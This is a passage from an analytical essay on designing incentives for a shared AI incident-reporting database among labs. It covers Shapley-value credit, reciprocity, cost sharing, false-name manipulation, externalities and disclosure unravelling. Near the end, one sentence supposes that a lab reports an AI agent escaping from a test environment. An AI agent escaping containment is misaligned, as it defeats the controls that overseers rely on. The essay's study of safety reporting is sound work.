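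The choice of flaw makes this worse. Hiding flaw 2 restores reciprocity because A and B share the credit for it, and they share it because both found it. A flaw that two labs found independently is probably the one a third lab is most likely to have.

The best defence of reciprocity is that it gives labs a reason to find and report more flaws. Suppose C discovers a fifth flaw. Its maximum credit rises to 8, and a reciprocal exchange can now share all of A's and B's flaws with C. But A and B can earn only 5 each, so the exchange has to withhold half of the new flaw's value from each of them, and some lab still misses a warning.

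Reciprocity can also discourage a lab from reporting. Suppose reporting flaw 4 would do 5 units of damage to C's reputation. Under full sharing, C receives 6 units and has a net gain of 1. In the reciprocal exchange it receives only 4, a net loss of 1, so it would rather stay silent, and A and B never learn about flaw 4. Even full access isn't always enough. A and B can't learn more than 4 units' worth from the others, so no access rule would make reporting worthwhile for them if it did 5 units of damage.

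In practice, withheld reports might also leak. These models assume that recipients can't pass data on, and Akrami, Garg and colleagues suggest enforcing this by sharing only the model updates that the data would produce. An incident report is much easier to leak, since an engineer at A could explain flaw 2 to a friend at C in a sentence.

### Urgent warnings, delay and cash

As a compromise, the database could send urgent warnings to everyone at once and use only the detailed analysis as a reward. A warning might say which tool to switch off, while the analysis would include logs, causes and tests. Suppose the warning accounts for 1.5 of the 2 units that a flaw is worth to a new reader, and the analysis for the other 0.5. If silent labs get the warnings anyway, A's reward for reporting falls from 4 units to 1, and C's falls from 6 to 1.5. The compromise prevents more accidents from existing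 reports but gives labs less reason to file new ones.

That trade seems right for dangerous flaws, where a missed warning could hurt someone. But the pool would have to rely on other incentives for any report that is more than a minor burden on a lab.

Delaying access is another option. *Cost Sharing Public Project with Minimum Release Delay* (Guo, Goel and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for security information. Companies that pay get the information first, and the rest get it free after a wait. An earlier paper, *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay* (2020), describes a non-profit system that tries to protect as many people as possible and delays the free release only as much as needed to collect the payments.

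The three labs could achieve reciprocity by delaying C's warnings instead of withholding them permanently. If a warning loses value at a steady rate, the pool could send C all three warnings after a third of their useful life has passed. C would receive 4 units instead of 6, A's and B's credits with C would each fall from 3 to 2, and every total would again be 4.

But a warning probably loses value fastest at the beginning, when other labs are running the same kind of system and have not yet hit the flaw. The delay also exposes C to three flaws temporarily instead of one permanently. Delaying access would suit analysis better than warnings.

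Whenever the labs can pay each other, hiding flaw 2 from C is a mistake, because payments can match rewards to credits without the waste. With full sharing, C could pay A and B 1 unit each, leaving A, B and C with 5, 5 and 4, which equal their credits. C would do as well as if the others had hidden the flaw from it, and A and B would each do better by 1.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Black-Box Model Sharing with Fair Rewards and Payoffs*, combine cash with access in a single formula. Their participants share a model's predictions instead of its training data. Each gets a basic reward in proportion to its contribution and can buy more. A participant that contributed a fraction s of the total and pays p gets extra access worth p / (1 − s), and the others split the payment in proportion to their contributions.

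Suppose the contributions of A, B and C are their four-flaw credits of 9, 9 and 6. C contributed a quarter of the total, and its basic access is worth 16. If C pays 6 units, split equally between A and B, it gets another 8 units of access, which brings it to the full 24. The labs' net gains are then 3, 3 and 2, in proportion to their credits. A lab with nothing to report, such as E, gets no discount but can buy access at face value, so it would no longer be shut out.

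Sim and colleagues left money out of their scheme partly because many organisations with valuable data lack funds. That reason makes sense for hospitals but is weak for the largest AI companies. A more serious obstacle is that the payments would require contracts between competitors. The payments also depend on what each lab says a report is worth to it, which gives C a reason to understate the value of learning about flaw 2.

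### Charging readers by Shapley cost sharing

Shapley cost sharing avoids that problem by asking readers to accept or refuse a price. It applies the Shapley value to the cost of running the pool, and works as follows when the cost is the same however many readers there are:

1. The pool divides its cost equally among everyone who wants access and offers each reader that price.
2. Readers who decline drop out and get no access.
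3. The pool divides the cost among those who remain and offers them the new, higher price.
4. It repeats this until everybody left accepts, or nobody is left.

The equal split is the Shapley value because the first reader to join adds the whole cost, the rest add nothing, and each reader comes first in the same number of possible joining orders.

Suppose the pool needs 24 units a year to pay the credits of A, B and C. Six companies value access at 12, 10, 9, 7, 5 and 3. The first price is 4 each, and the sixth company declines. The price then rises to 4.8, which the other five accept. The pool covers its cost, but the sixth company loses access worth 3 units that would have cost nothing to provide.

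No reader pays more than it agreed to, and the payments exactly cover the cost. No reader can gain by misstating what access is worth to it, because refusing a price below that value only loses it access and accepting a price above it only makes it overpay. Mazorra (2024) notes in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* that groups of readers can't gain by coordinating false bids either. These guarantees assume that each reader bids under one name.

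They also assume that a reader wants only access from the pool. A lab that expects 9 units in credit if the pool is funded might accept a price well above what access is worth to it, to make sure the pool is funded. The operator could deal with this by raising the money from companies that use AI agents but don't contribute reports.

The drawback is inefficiency. Roughgarden and Sundararajan (2009), in *Quantifying Inefficiency in Cost-Sharing Mechanisms*, point out that no scheme can always be truthful, cover its costs exactly and produce the best outcome. They measure how far Shapley cost sharing can fall short. If the best outcome would serve k readers, the loss is at most (Hₖ − 1) times the cost of serving them, where

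Hₖ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k

For six readers, H₆ is 2.45. The worst case occurs when the six value access at just under 24, 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and 4. The first price is 4, which is slightly more than access is worth to the last reader, who declines. The price rises to 4.8 and the next one declines, and so on until the first reader faces the whole cost of 24 and declines too. The pool closes, although access was worth almost 58.8 in total and cost 24. The loss is nearly 34.8, or 1.45 times the cost.

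*Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* (Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues, 2018) proves that Shapley cost sharing has the smallest worst-case loss among truthful, budget-balanced schemes that treat equal bidders equally and don't use chance.

Letting everyone in would make the funding problem worse. Mazorra compares schemes by adding the cost of the service to the value lost by people who don't get it, then dividing by the lowest possible total. For six readers, the worst-case ratio under Shapley cost sharing is 2.45. If a truthful scheme that covers its costs must serve either everyone or no one, its worst-case ratio is at least 5.17, because one reader with a low value can prevent everyone from being served.

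For a safety database, though, it matters who drops out. Readers decline access when they think it is worth little, and a company may think that because it has underestimated its own risks.

Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by charging only for early access. Their scheme uses Shapley cost sharing before a deadline and then releases the information free, provided enough readers are willing to pay. With 500 readers whose values are spread evenly, they can set the deadline so early that the longest wait averages about 1% of the information's useful life. Under ordinary cost sharing, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 500 never gets access.

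Small pools can't rely on such large numbers. If the six companies in the first example could read everything for free after half its useful life, early access would be worth half as much to them, or 23 units in total. The pool needs 24 units, so it could not cover this even by charging each company the most it would pay.

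## Symmetry when costs differ and labs can use several names

The symmetry axiom gives labs A and B equal credit, 9 units each in the four-flaw example, because their reports are worth the same to the pool. But A's reports cost it 9 units (8 for the embarrassing flaw 1 and 1 for flaw 2), while B's two reports cost it 2. After costs, A gains nothing by reporting and B gains 7.

Symmetry also takes the list of players as given. If labs can report anonymously, one lab can appear as several players, and a rule that treats all players equally will favour that lab.

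### Subtracting each lab's cost

An obvious fix is to subtract costs from the value function, so that the worth of a group is the worth of its data minus what its members lose by reporting:

u(S) = v(S) − Σ cᵢ

The sum runs over the labs in S, and cᵢ is lab i's cost. This is v plus a second game in which each lab brings only its own cost. In that second game lab i adds −cᵢ to every group it joins, so its Shapley value is −cᵢ. By additivity,

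φᵢ(u) = φᵢ(v) − cᵢ

With costs of 9, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, the Shapley values of the new game are 0, 7 and 5. These are what the labs have left after paying their own costs, so subtracting the costs doesn't change the pool's payments of 9, 9 and 6.

Subtracting costs did change the payments in the earlier example of an attack on three labs, where it produced 10, 4 and 4. That calculation assumed that a group with an incomplete set of logs would not file them and so would have no costs. If every group had to bear its members' costs regardless, the payments would go back to 6 each. The same assumption doesn't help A with flaw 1, because reporting that flaw costs 8 and brings in 6, so a group that could choose what to file would leave it out.

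### Weighted Shapley values

In his doctoral thesis, also from 1953, Shapley proposed a version of his rule without symmetry. Each player has a weight, and when several players are all needed to produce something, they divide it in proportion to their weights. *On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) gives the example of two people whose joint project succeeds only if one works harder than the other, but the ordinary Shapley value would split the profit equally.

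Weights work well for the attack on three labs, where an equal split of the 18 units gave the first lab less than its cost. With weights equal to the labs' costs of 7, 1 and 1, the credits become 14, 2 and 2, and every lab gains by reporting.

With overlapping data, a larger weight can lower a lab's credit. A's credit in the four-flaw example is 12, the worth of its data alone, minus its share of a 6-unit correction for the flaw that B also reported. The weights also divide this correction, so if A has a weight of 3 and B a weight of 1, A bears 4.5 units instead of 3, and its credit falls from 9 to 7.5. Guillermo Owen pointed out this effect in 1968, and Haeringer's *A New Weight Scheme for the Shapley Value* (1998) illustrates it with a game in which tripling a player's weight lowers its credit from 2 to 1.8. Owen explained that a weight measures how slowly a player joins the group, not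 how much power it has. Joining late helps a player whose data completes a set but hurts one whose data another player has already supplied.

Kalai and Samet also describe a dual version, which they recommend for sharing costs. Applied to the four flaws, it divides the 6 units for flaw 2 in proportion to the weights of the labs that reported it. Lab A gets 4.5 of them, and the credits become 10.5, 7.5 and 6. A pool with unequal weights can't use one version for both complementary and overlapping data. With three or more players, the two versions coincide only when all the weights are equal, which gives the ordinary Shapley value.

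Even under the dual version, A would not report flaw 1, because it already gets all 6 units for that flaw. A larger share of the units for flaw 2 would not change this if A could collect it without reporting flaw 1. The pool could make A's weight conditional on reporting both flaws, but A would then need more than 5 of the 6 units for flaw 2, leaving B with less than the 1 unit its own report costs.

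Kalai and Samet's axioms don't recommend any particular weights, and they suggest looking at factors such as bargaining ability, patience or past experience. The people running an incident pool would want to base the weights on reputational costs, which mostly only the labs know. In the attack example, if the first lab claims a cost of 16 instead of 7, its credit rises from 14 to 16 and the other two get 1 each, just enough to cover their costs. If the others then also claim 16, the credits return to 6 each and the finding is lost again.

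The pool could accept only documented costs, such as legal bills. Labs would then struggle to claim for lost business, because customers rarely say in writing that they left over an incident report. Fixed weights for each type of incident would be harder to manipulate, but they would be too low for some labs and too high for others.

### Is equal credit fair?

Whether A has a legitimate complaint depends on what the credit is for. If it is a price for information, equal credit seems fair. Readers learn as much from A's reports as from B's, and buyers don't normally pay more for something because it was painful to produce.

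Compensating labs for the embarrassment of reporting could also reward bad conduct. Flaw 1 may be so embarrassing because A ignored two internal warnings about it. It would be strange to give A more than a careful lab for that reason, and a lab that expected such compensation would have less reason to avoid embarrassing failures.

On the other hand, the symmetry axiom may not suit labs whose reputational costs differ. Kalai and Samet write that it rests on the assumption that players are alike in every respect that the game leaves out, and v leaves out reputational cost. A high cost also isn't necessarily the lab's fault. Lab A might lose 8 units because most of its revenue comes from one nervous customer, whereas a lab with thousands of small customers could report the same flaw and lose 1. Equal credit then leaves the more exposed lab to bear the extra cost of a warning that everyone else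 uses.

Equal credit is probably a fair way to pay labs for information but a poor way to compensate them for their costs, and a pool should handle the two separately. It could pay A and B 9 units each for their information, then reimburse costs that a lab can document and did not cause through its own negligence. The reimbursements would need another source of funding, because the efficiency axiom requires the credits to add up to all 24 units.

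### One lab under several names

Anonymity reduces the cost of reporting, which can be enough to get a report like A's on flaw 1. But if labs don't identify themselves to the pool, one lab can use several false names and look like separate contributors.

*Coalitional Games in Open Anonymous Environments* (Yokoo, Conitzer and colleagues, 2005) shows how a lab can gain credit by using several names. Suppose a finding requires three pieces of data, and anything less is worth nothing. One lab has one piece and another has two. Both labs are necessary, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/2 of the credit. If the second lab submits its two pieces under different names, there appear to be three necessary contributors, and each name gets 1/3. The second lab then receives 2/3 in total, and the honest lab's share falls to 1/3.

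Other rules have the same weakness. Yokoo and colleagues prove that no rule can meet all three of these conditions:

- names that are interchangeable in the value function get equal credit;
- the credits add up to the full value;
- no lab can gain by dividing its data among several names.

The example above is enough to prove this. Any rule that meets the first two conditions must give two necessary names 1/2 each, because they are interchangeable. For the same reason, it must give three necessary names 1/3 each. A lab with two of the three pieces can turn the first situation into the second by using another name, which raises its credit from 1/2 to 2/3. The rule therefore fails the third condition.

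This argument does not use the null player axiom or additivity, so dropping them would not help. It applies to every rule that depends only on the value of each group of names.

The gain can be large. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, consider n contributors who each hold a necessary part of something. If one of them divides its part among k names, its Shapley credit is multiplied by

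nk / (n + k − 1)

With six labs, a lab that uses two names gets 71% more credit. Each further name adds less than the one before. If two labs share a finding worth 18 units, one of them can raise its credit from 9 to 12 with a second name and to 13.5 with a third.

A fee of more than 3 units for each name after the first would make using several names unprofitable, but the pool can't tell which names are extra, so it would have to charge for every name. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek) proposes something similar for a market in training data. Anyone who contributes data also has to buy a model, so a contributor who uses false names has to buy another model for each one. An incident pool could require each name to buy a subscription, but that would discourage honest labs with only one small report to make as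 well as false names.

Splitting doesn't always increase a lab's total credit. If A reports flaw 1 under one name and flaw 2 under another, the two names get 6 and 3, the same 9 as before. Splitting helped in the earlier examples because the pieces were complementary. Yokoo and colleagues also show that working out whether a lab can gain from false names is NP-complete, so it may be impractical in a large and complicated game. That difficulty doesn't offer much protection when a lab knows it holds two of three necessary logs.

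Labs can also gain by posing as a single lab. In an earlier example, A had a log of the first half of an attack, B and C had identical logs of the second half, and the credits were 4, 1 and 1. If B and C report under one name, the pool has two contributors, both necessary, and each gets 3 units. B and C then share 3 units instead of 2, and A loses 1.

### Crediting the data instead of the lab

One answer is to treat each piece of data as a player, calculate its Shapley value, and credit each lab with the total for the pieces it submitted. In the example with three necessary pieces, each piece gets 1/3, so the lab with two of them gets 2/3 whether it uses one name or two. Labs can't gain by merging either, because the credit for a piece no longer depends on who submitted it.

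Assigning credit to each piece of data protects against false names and merging, but Yokoo and colleagues found that it can reward a lab for hiding data. Suppose A has the first half of the attack and B has two different logs of the second half, either of which would complete the record. If the total credit is 6 units, A's piece gets 4 and B's logs get 1 each. If B hides one log, the remaining two pieces are both necessary and get 3 each, so B's share rises from 1/3 to 1/2.

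The pool loses nothing in that case, because B's second log was redundant. But if each of B's logs also contains a separate warning worth half a unit, B earns 3 units by submitting both logs and 3.5 by submitting one. B therefore hides the other, and nobody else sees the warning in that log.

The method also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a piece. A lab that can no longer gain by using two names may still gain by splitting one log into two files and calling each a piece. Yokoo and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming the organiser knows every possible piece in advance.

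### The anonymity-proof Shapley value

Yokoo and colleagues proposed a version of the core that resists splitting, merging and hiding, but for some value functions no division qualifies. Three years later, Ohta, Conitzer and colleagues (2008), in *Anonymity-proof Shapley Value*, found a rule that always gives an answer. It works as follows:

1. The pool lists every piece of data that anyone might submit. Call this list T.
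2. It calculates the ordinary Shapley value of each piece, as if all of T had arrived.
3. It divides the worth of the pieces that do arrive, S, in proportion to those values.

As a formula, the credit for piece s is

v(S) × φₛ(T) / Σ φₜ(T)

where the sum runs over the pieces in S. In the attack example, the Shapley values on the full list are 4 for A's log and 1 for each of B's. If B submits both logs, it gets 2 of the 6 units, as before. If it hides one, the remaining pieces have values of 4 and 1, so B gets one fifth of 6, or 1.2. Hiding a piece can never help under this rule, because it reduces the lab's share of the total and can't increase the total.

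Credits still add up to v(S), but Shapley's symmetry, additivity and null player axioms now hold only for the full list. Suppose B really has only one log of the second half. A gets 4.8 units and B gets 1.2, because somebody might have had another copy of B's log. B could reasonably call this unfair, since its log is exactly as necessary as A's.

Ohta and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose an incident can be reconstructed from logs a and b, or from logs c and d, and a reconstruction is worth 1 unit. One lab holds a, b and c, and another holds d. If the first lab hides c, then d is useless, so the first lab gets the whole unit under the null player axiom. To stop it from hiding c, the rule has to give the lab at least 1 unit when it submits all three logs. The same argument works for any three of the four logs. Adding up the four cases counts each log three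 times, so the total credit must be at least 4/3, but there is only 1 unit to distribute.

Ohta and colleagues' rule stayed fairly close to the ordinary Shapley value in games they generated at random. The average difference was about 0.1 on a scale where 0 means the same division and 1 means a completely different one.

The list is a much bigger obstacle for an incident pool, which exists largely to find out about failures nobody had thought of. The organiser has to know beforehand every piece that might exist and what every combination would be worth. The rule also assumes that a piece is worth nothing alone, which suits a fragment of a log but not an ordinary report of a flaw. The rule might be useful after a known attack, when investigators can list the logs that would help and want every lab to hand over everything it has.

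### Reporting the same flaw twice

Both papers assume that every piece of data is unique. But a lab can copy an incident report in seconds and file it again under an alias.

Suppose A also reports flaw 2 under a second name. Three names have then reported the flaw, so each gets 2 of its 6 units. A collects two shares, and its credit rises from 9 to 10. B's credit falls from 9 to 8, although B has done nothing differently and the pool has gained no new information. Kalai and Samet prove that if any one member of a group can do the group's part, the members' combined Shapley credit equals what the group would get under the dual version if its weight were its number of members. A's second name therefore gives it a weight of 2.

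In *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2022) work out what happens with any number of copies. They assume that data overlaps and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. Under the Shapley value, the copier's total credit never falls as it adds copies, but each copy brings a smaller gain than the last. The total approaches v({i}), the worth of the copier's data alone. Under the Banzhaf value, which gives every group equal weight, the first copy leaves the copier's total unchanged, and further copies reduce it, eventually to zero.

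In the four-flaw example, copying both of A's reports gives the following credits.

| Extra copies | A, Shapley | B, Shapley | A, Banzhaf | B, Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 10.5 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| 3 | 10.8 | 7.2 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| No limit | 12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Copying increases A's credit under the Shapley value because it gives A more chances to come early in the random order, when its data adds the most value. Han and colleagues show that rewording the copies to make them look different adds almost nothing to A's gain if the changes themselves add almost no value.

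The Banzhaf value removes A's gain from copying, but not the harm to B. One copy leaves A's credit at 9 and still lowers B's by 1.5 units, which A might consider worthwhile if B is a competitor. The credits also no longer add up to 24. If the pool scales them up to that total, A gets 9.6 and again gains from copying. Burnat and Davidson warn that rescaling Banzhaf credits can turn a loss from false names into a gain.

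The Banzhaf value also penalises labs for honestly reporting the same flaw. If six labs discover a flaw independently, they receive about 1.1 units in total under the Banzhaf value, compared with 6 under the Shapley value. Yet the pool probably especially wants to hear about a flaw that affects six labs.

Han and colleagues suggest another rule, the Robust Shapley value, which gives less weight to what a lab adds to small groups. In the example, it gives A, B and C credits of 7, 7 and 5, and a single copy lowers A's credit to 6. But the rule leaves 5 of the 24 units undistributed, and C loses a unit although nobody else reported its flaw.

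The pool could instead look for copies and remove them. Burnat and Davidson tested this on simulated data from eight contributors. One of them copied some of its records and spread its data over several names, which raised its Shapley payment to 1.74 times the honest level. Grouping near-identical records before calculating credit reduced this to 0.96. When the contributor divided different records among three names without copying any, its payment was 1.60 times the honest level, and grouping similar records made no difference. Bringing it back to 1 required knowing which names belonged to the same contributor.

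A similarity check is riskier for incident reports than for training data, because two honest reports of the same flaw should look alike. In the simulation, a check that was too loose grouped records from unrelated contributors and raised the return from splitting to 1.84 times the honest level. Even correct grouping leaves splitting profitable. If the pool groups all three reports of flaw 2 and divides the 6 units equally among the names behind them, A still gets 4 because it holds two of the names. The pool can give A and B 3 each only if it can identify both of those names as A's.

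### An intermediary that knows who reported

Burnat and Davidson cite an argument from 2002 that an open computer network can't prevent false names without a trusted authority or a scarce resource. With a fee for each name, the scarce resource is money. The trusted authority could be an intermediary that knows which lab sent each report but doesn't tell anyone else, an arrangement aviation has used for decades.

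Each lab would register once and prove its identity. The intermediary would remove identifying details from each lab's reports and combine them before calculating credit. Lab A could still report flaw 2 twice, but the credits would stay at 9, 9 and 6. This doesn't contradict the 2005 theorem, because a lab could no longer split itself into two players.

The same arrangement helps when reporting hurts some labs more than others. If confidentiality reduces the harm enough for A to report flaw 1, A needs no special weight, and nobody has to ask A how much the report would hurt it.

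However, an intermediary can't prevent hiding, because it sees only what labs send. It can't prevent merging either, because B and C can agree privately that B will submit both labs' logs and share the credit. It also has to decide what counts as one lab. A developer might report through a subsidiary, a contractor or a start-up in which it owns a large stake, and some of these will have found the incident themselves. Rules on ownership would settle most cases, but someone would probably exploit the ambiguity first.

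The list of names is also a risk. A court might order the intermediary to produce it, or an employee might leak it, and labs would then lose all the protection at once. The intermediary could limit the damage by deleting the link between a report and its sender after calculating the credit, but then no one could check the credit later or notice if the lab reported the same flaw again the following year.

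Payments can also reveal a lab's identity. If the pool publishes how much it paid for each report, and a lab's accounts show income of the same amount, a competitor can match the two. Paying each lab a single annual total would make this harder, as would publishing reports in batches.

How much an intermediary can do depends on the size of the pool. In a pool with hundreds of contributors, false names are a serious threat, and a report could plausibly have come from many places. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum's exchange already know each other, so false names are hardly a problem there. But if one of them describes an agent that escaped from a particular kind of test environment, the other five can probably guess which company reported it.

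## When one lab's report changes its rivals' position

An ordinary value function gives each group of labs a single value, regardless of what labs outside the group do. This works when a report only adds information to the pool, but fails when a report sends customers from the lab that filed it to a competitor, because each lab's position then depends on what its competitors report.

Suppose labs A and B can each file one report, and an outside fund pays 3 units for each report. A lab that reports also loses 4 units of business to the other lab. (In the two-lab example at the start, some of the loss was legal expense that neither lab recovered. Here the rival gains the full amount lost.) If both labs report, the two transfers cancel out.

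| | Lab B reports | Lab B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A reports** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 1, B gains 4 |
| **Lab A stays silent** | A gains 4, B loses 1 | Neither gains |

As in the earlier example, each lab does better by staying silent whatever the other does (a dominant strategy, in game theory). Both labs therefore stay silent and get nothing, although each would get 3 if both reported.

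On its own, lab A is worth 4 if lab B reports and 0 if B doesn't, but v(A) must be a single number. The classic definition, from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, sets a group's value to the amount it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Each lab can guarantee itself 0 by staying silent, and the two together can get 6, so the Shapley credits are 3 each. These credits satisfy all four axioms, but neither lab reports. A credit of more than 4 per report would lead both labs to report, but the fund would then pay more than 8 units for reports worth 6, which the efficiency axiom forbids.

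### A value that takes account of threats

Kohlberg and Neyman (2021), in *Cooperative strategic games*, start from the full payoff table instead of a value function. Their value builds on work by Nash, Shapley and John Harsanyi. It imagines each group S playing against everyone else, with S trying to make the difference between its own total payoff and the others' total as large as possible. The largest difference that S can guarantee is its threat power, δ(S). A player's value is the average threat power of the groups that include it, taken first over groups of each size and then over the sizes. For two labs this comes to

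value of A = ½ δ(A) + ½ δ(A and B)

where δ(A and B) is the most the two labs can earn together.

In the table above, neither lab can guarantee itself an advantage over the other, so δ(A) is 0 and each lab's value is 3, the same as its Shapley credit. The two methods differ when one lab loses less business by reporting than the other does. Suppose B loses only 1 unit of business to A when B reports, and everything else stays the same.

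| | Lab B reports | Lab B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A reports** | A gains 0, B gains 6 | A loses 1, B gains 4 |
| **Lab A stays silent** | A gains 1, B gains 2 | Neither gains |

B now does better by reporting, whatever A does, and A still does better by staying silent. Under the classic definition, v(A) is 0, because B could withhold its report and leave A with nothing, and v(B) is 2. The Shapley credits are therefore 2 for A and 4 for B. But withholding the report is a poor threat, because B would lose 2 units and A would lose only 1. Kohlberg and Neyman's value takes B's loss into account and gives A 2.5 and B 3.5. Since B collects all 6 units when both labs report, it would have to transfer 2.5 of them to A.

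Kohlberg and Neyman keep Shapley's axioms of efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player, restated for games in which players choose actions. They add a fifth, balanced threats, which requires that every player get zero if every group's threat power is zero, including that of all the players together. They prove that only one value satisfies the five axioms, and that it never gives a player less than the player could guarantee alone.

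One example concerns the price of information. A firm can earn 4 units if it and a partner choose the technology the market will favour, and a third firm knows which one that is. The informed firm's value is 1. If a fourth firm has the same knowledge, the two informed firms get 1/3 each, so together they earn less than one did alone. Labs that discover the same flaw would be in a similar position if they bargained over it.

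This value works better as a forecast of what labs could extract from each other than as a guide to fair credit. In the uneven example, A gets half a unit more than its Shapley credit only because B would hurt itself by withholding its report. That strengthens A's bargaining position but is unrelated to what A's report adds to the pool.

### Extending the axioms to three or more labs

The older approach uses a partition function, which is like a value function except that a group's worth also depends on how the outsiders organise themselves. This function can't represent the two-lab example, because a single outsider has nobody to join. Externalities of this kind (effects that one group has on another) require at least three players.

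Suppose labs A and B each hold half the log of an attack. The fund pays 12 units for the complete log and nothing for half of it. Publishing the log costs A and B 1.5 units each in business that moves to lab C. C's own report is worth 6 and doesn't affect the other labs. C is worth 6 if A and B act separately and 9 if they work together. A and B together are worth 9, and all three labs together are worth 18.

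The extensions of the Shapley value divide these 18 units differently. The last column below shows how much C would have to pay A and B out of the 3 units of business it gains from them.

| Rule | A | B | C | C hands back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myerson's value | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 | 0 |
| Average over how outsiders might group | 5.25 | 5.25 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Externality-free value | 5.5 | 5.5 | 7 | 2 |

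Myerson (1977) made the first of these extensions in *Values of games in partition function form*. He kept symmetry and additivity but replaced efficiency and the null player axiom with a single "carrier" axiom, as Macho-Stadler, Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein (2017) explain in *Extensions of the Shapley value for Environments with Externalities*. A carrier is a set of players whose arrangement determines the worth of every group, and the axiom divides all the value among the carrier's members. Macho-Stadler et al. object that a player outside the carrier can still matter. In their example, player 1 can earn something alone only if players 2 and 3 have joined together, yet Myerson's value treats players 2 and 3 as dummies and gives them nothing.

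De Clippel and Serrano (2008) derive a benchmark and a range around it in *Marginal Contributions and Externalities in the Value*. Their 2007 version splits the effect of a player leaving a group into two steps. First, the player leaves and stands alone, and the group loses the player's intrinsic marginal contribution. The player may then join another group, and any further change in the first group's worth is an externality.

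The externality-free value is the only one that satisfies efficiency and symmetry and makes a player's payoff depend only on intrinsic marginal contributions. It is the Shapley value calculated as if the players outside a coalition always acted separately, so C alone counts as worth 6. Shapley's four axioms lead to the same value if a null player is defined as one whose intrinsic marginal contributions are all zero.

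De Clippel and Serrano also allow externalities to affect payoffs. If a player's payoff must never fall when the player's contributions rise, and those contributions include externalities, their axioms allow a range of payoffs. In the example, C may get between 7 and 8 units, and A and B between 5 and 5.5 each. Myerson's 9 for C is outside this range. The range narrows to a single payoff for each player when externalities affect all players alike, as they would if each lab gained the same amount from an agreement between the other two.

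The average in the middle row comes from an earlier paper by Macho-Stadler and colleagues. It gives equal weight to the cases in which A and B act together and separately, so C counts as worth 7.5 alone. The average satisfies efficiency, additivity, a null player axiom and a stronger form of symmetry, along with a further axiom that treats players alike whether they create an externality by joining together or by staying apart. Casajus, Funaki and Huettner (2025) derive the same value from different principles in *Balanced contributions, consistency, and value for games with externalities*. Those principles also characterise the ordinary Shapley value, which is some evidence that the average is its natural extension.

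*The Shapley Axiomatization for Values in Partition Function Games* (2013) shows that once someone has defined a marginal contribution for games with externalities, Shapley's four axioms again determine a single value. A pool's members would therefore have to argue about the definition, and C would prefer one that let it keep all the business it gained.

C also has a reason not to join. If A and B publish their log anyway, C gets 9 outside the agreement but only 7 or 7.5 inside it under the two rules that require it to give something back. These values assume that everyone has already agreed to cooperate. De Clippel and Serrano find that when players choose their groups first, the groups that form can be inefficient.

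### Whether silence gives a lab away

Not reporting is the dominant strategy in the two-lab table, but this depends on customers punishing labs that report and ignoring labs that don't. Customers who notice that a lab isn't reporting might wonder what it is hiding.

Suppose each lab's safety record scores between 0 and 10, with every score equally likely, and each lab gains 1 unit for every point customers believe it scored. If all the labs keep their records private, customers assume each scored the average, 5. Labs that scored above 5 therefore gain by publishing. Customers then know that any lab that hasn't published scored below 5, and assume it scored 2.5 on average, so labs above 2.5 publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only a lab that scored 0 has nothing to gain by publishing.

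Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves a version of this for a salesman who decides what to tell a buyer about a product, and credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The salesman discloses everything relevant in every equilibrium where the buyer responds sensibly to any report. The result depends on five premises, most of which fit incident reporting poorly.

1. *The salesman can leave things out but can't lie.* Outsiders can check some logs and rerun some tests, but a lab controls most of the evidence about its own failures.
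2. *Disclosure is free.* A lab that reports may face legal costs and investigations even if its record is better than average.
3. *The buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something.* Milgrom concedes that this amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Customers can't verify that for an AI lab.
4. *The buyer takes the salesman's motives into account.* Large corporate customers may do this, but many users probably never ask whether a lab has published its incidents.
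5. *The salesman always wants the buyer to think better of the product.* This holds for labs and customers, but a lab may not want its rivals to think its models are more capable.

Unravelling also has to start with a lab that has good news. Incident reports are bad news, so the first lab to publish would need to prove a clean record, and it can't do that by showing an absence of reports unless someone has audited its monitoring. Confidentiality further weakens the pressure to disclose, because customers can't draw any conclusion from a lab's silence if an intermediary hides which labs contribute.

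Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 how a cost of disclosure stops the process. If publishing costs 2 units in the example, labs with scores below 4 stay silent, and customers assume that a silent lab scored 2. A lab that scores exactly 4 gets 2 either way, since publishing earns it 4 and costs it 2. A credit of 1 for publishing would cut the net cost to 1, and only labs below 2 would stay silent. Credit can therefore restart unravelling without covering every lab's full loss, as long as customers can see who has published.

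In 1985 Ronald Dye gave another explanation, in which disclosure is free but outsiders don't know whether there is anything to disclose. Suppose half the labs have never monitored their agents well enough to know their own scores. Some silent labs are then hiding bad scores, and others don't know their scores. Customers settle on an estimate of about 4.1 for a silent lab, and labs that know they score below that stay silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* likewise finds that unravelling breaks down when the audience is unsure what the sender knows. The remedy here is to audit labs' monitoring, so that customers can tell which silent labs know their scores.

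Milgrom describes a third way bad news can stay hidden. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, there is an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A lab could publish dozens of flattering test results and omit a bad one, and a busy customer might not notice.

*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the evidence from health care, education and finance and concludes that unravelling often doesn't happen in practice, which creates a need for disclosure by third parties. There is little reason to expect AI labs to differ.

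### A warning that speeds up a rival

A report can help a competitor by driving customers away from the lab that filed it. A rival may also read a safety warning as evidence that the lab that issued it has made progress, and speed up its own research in response.

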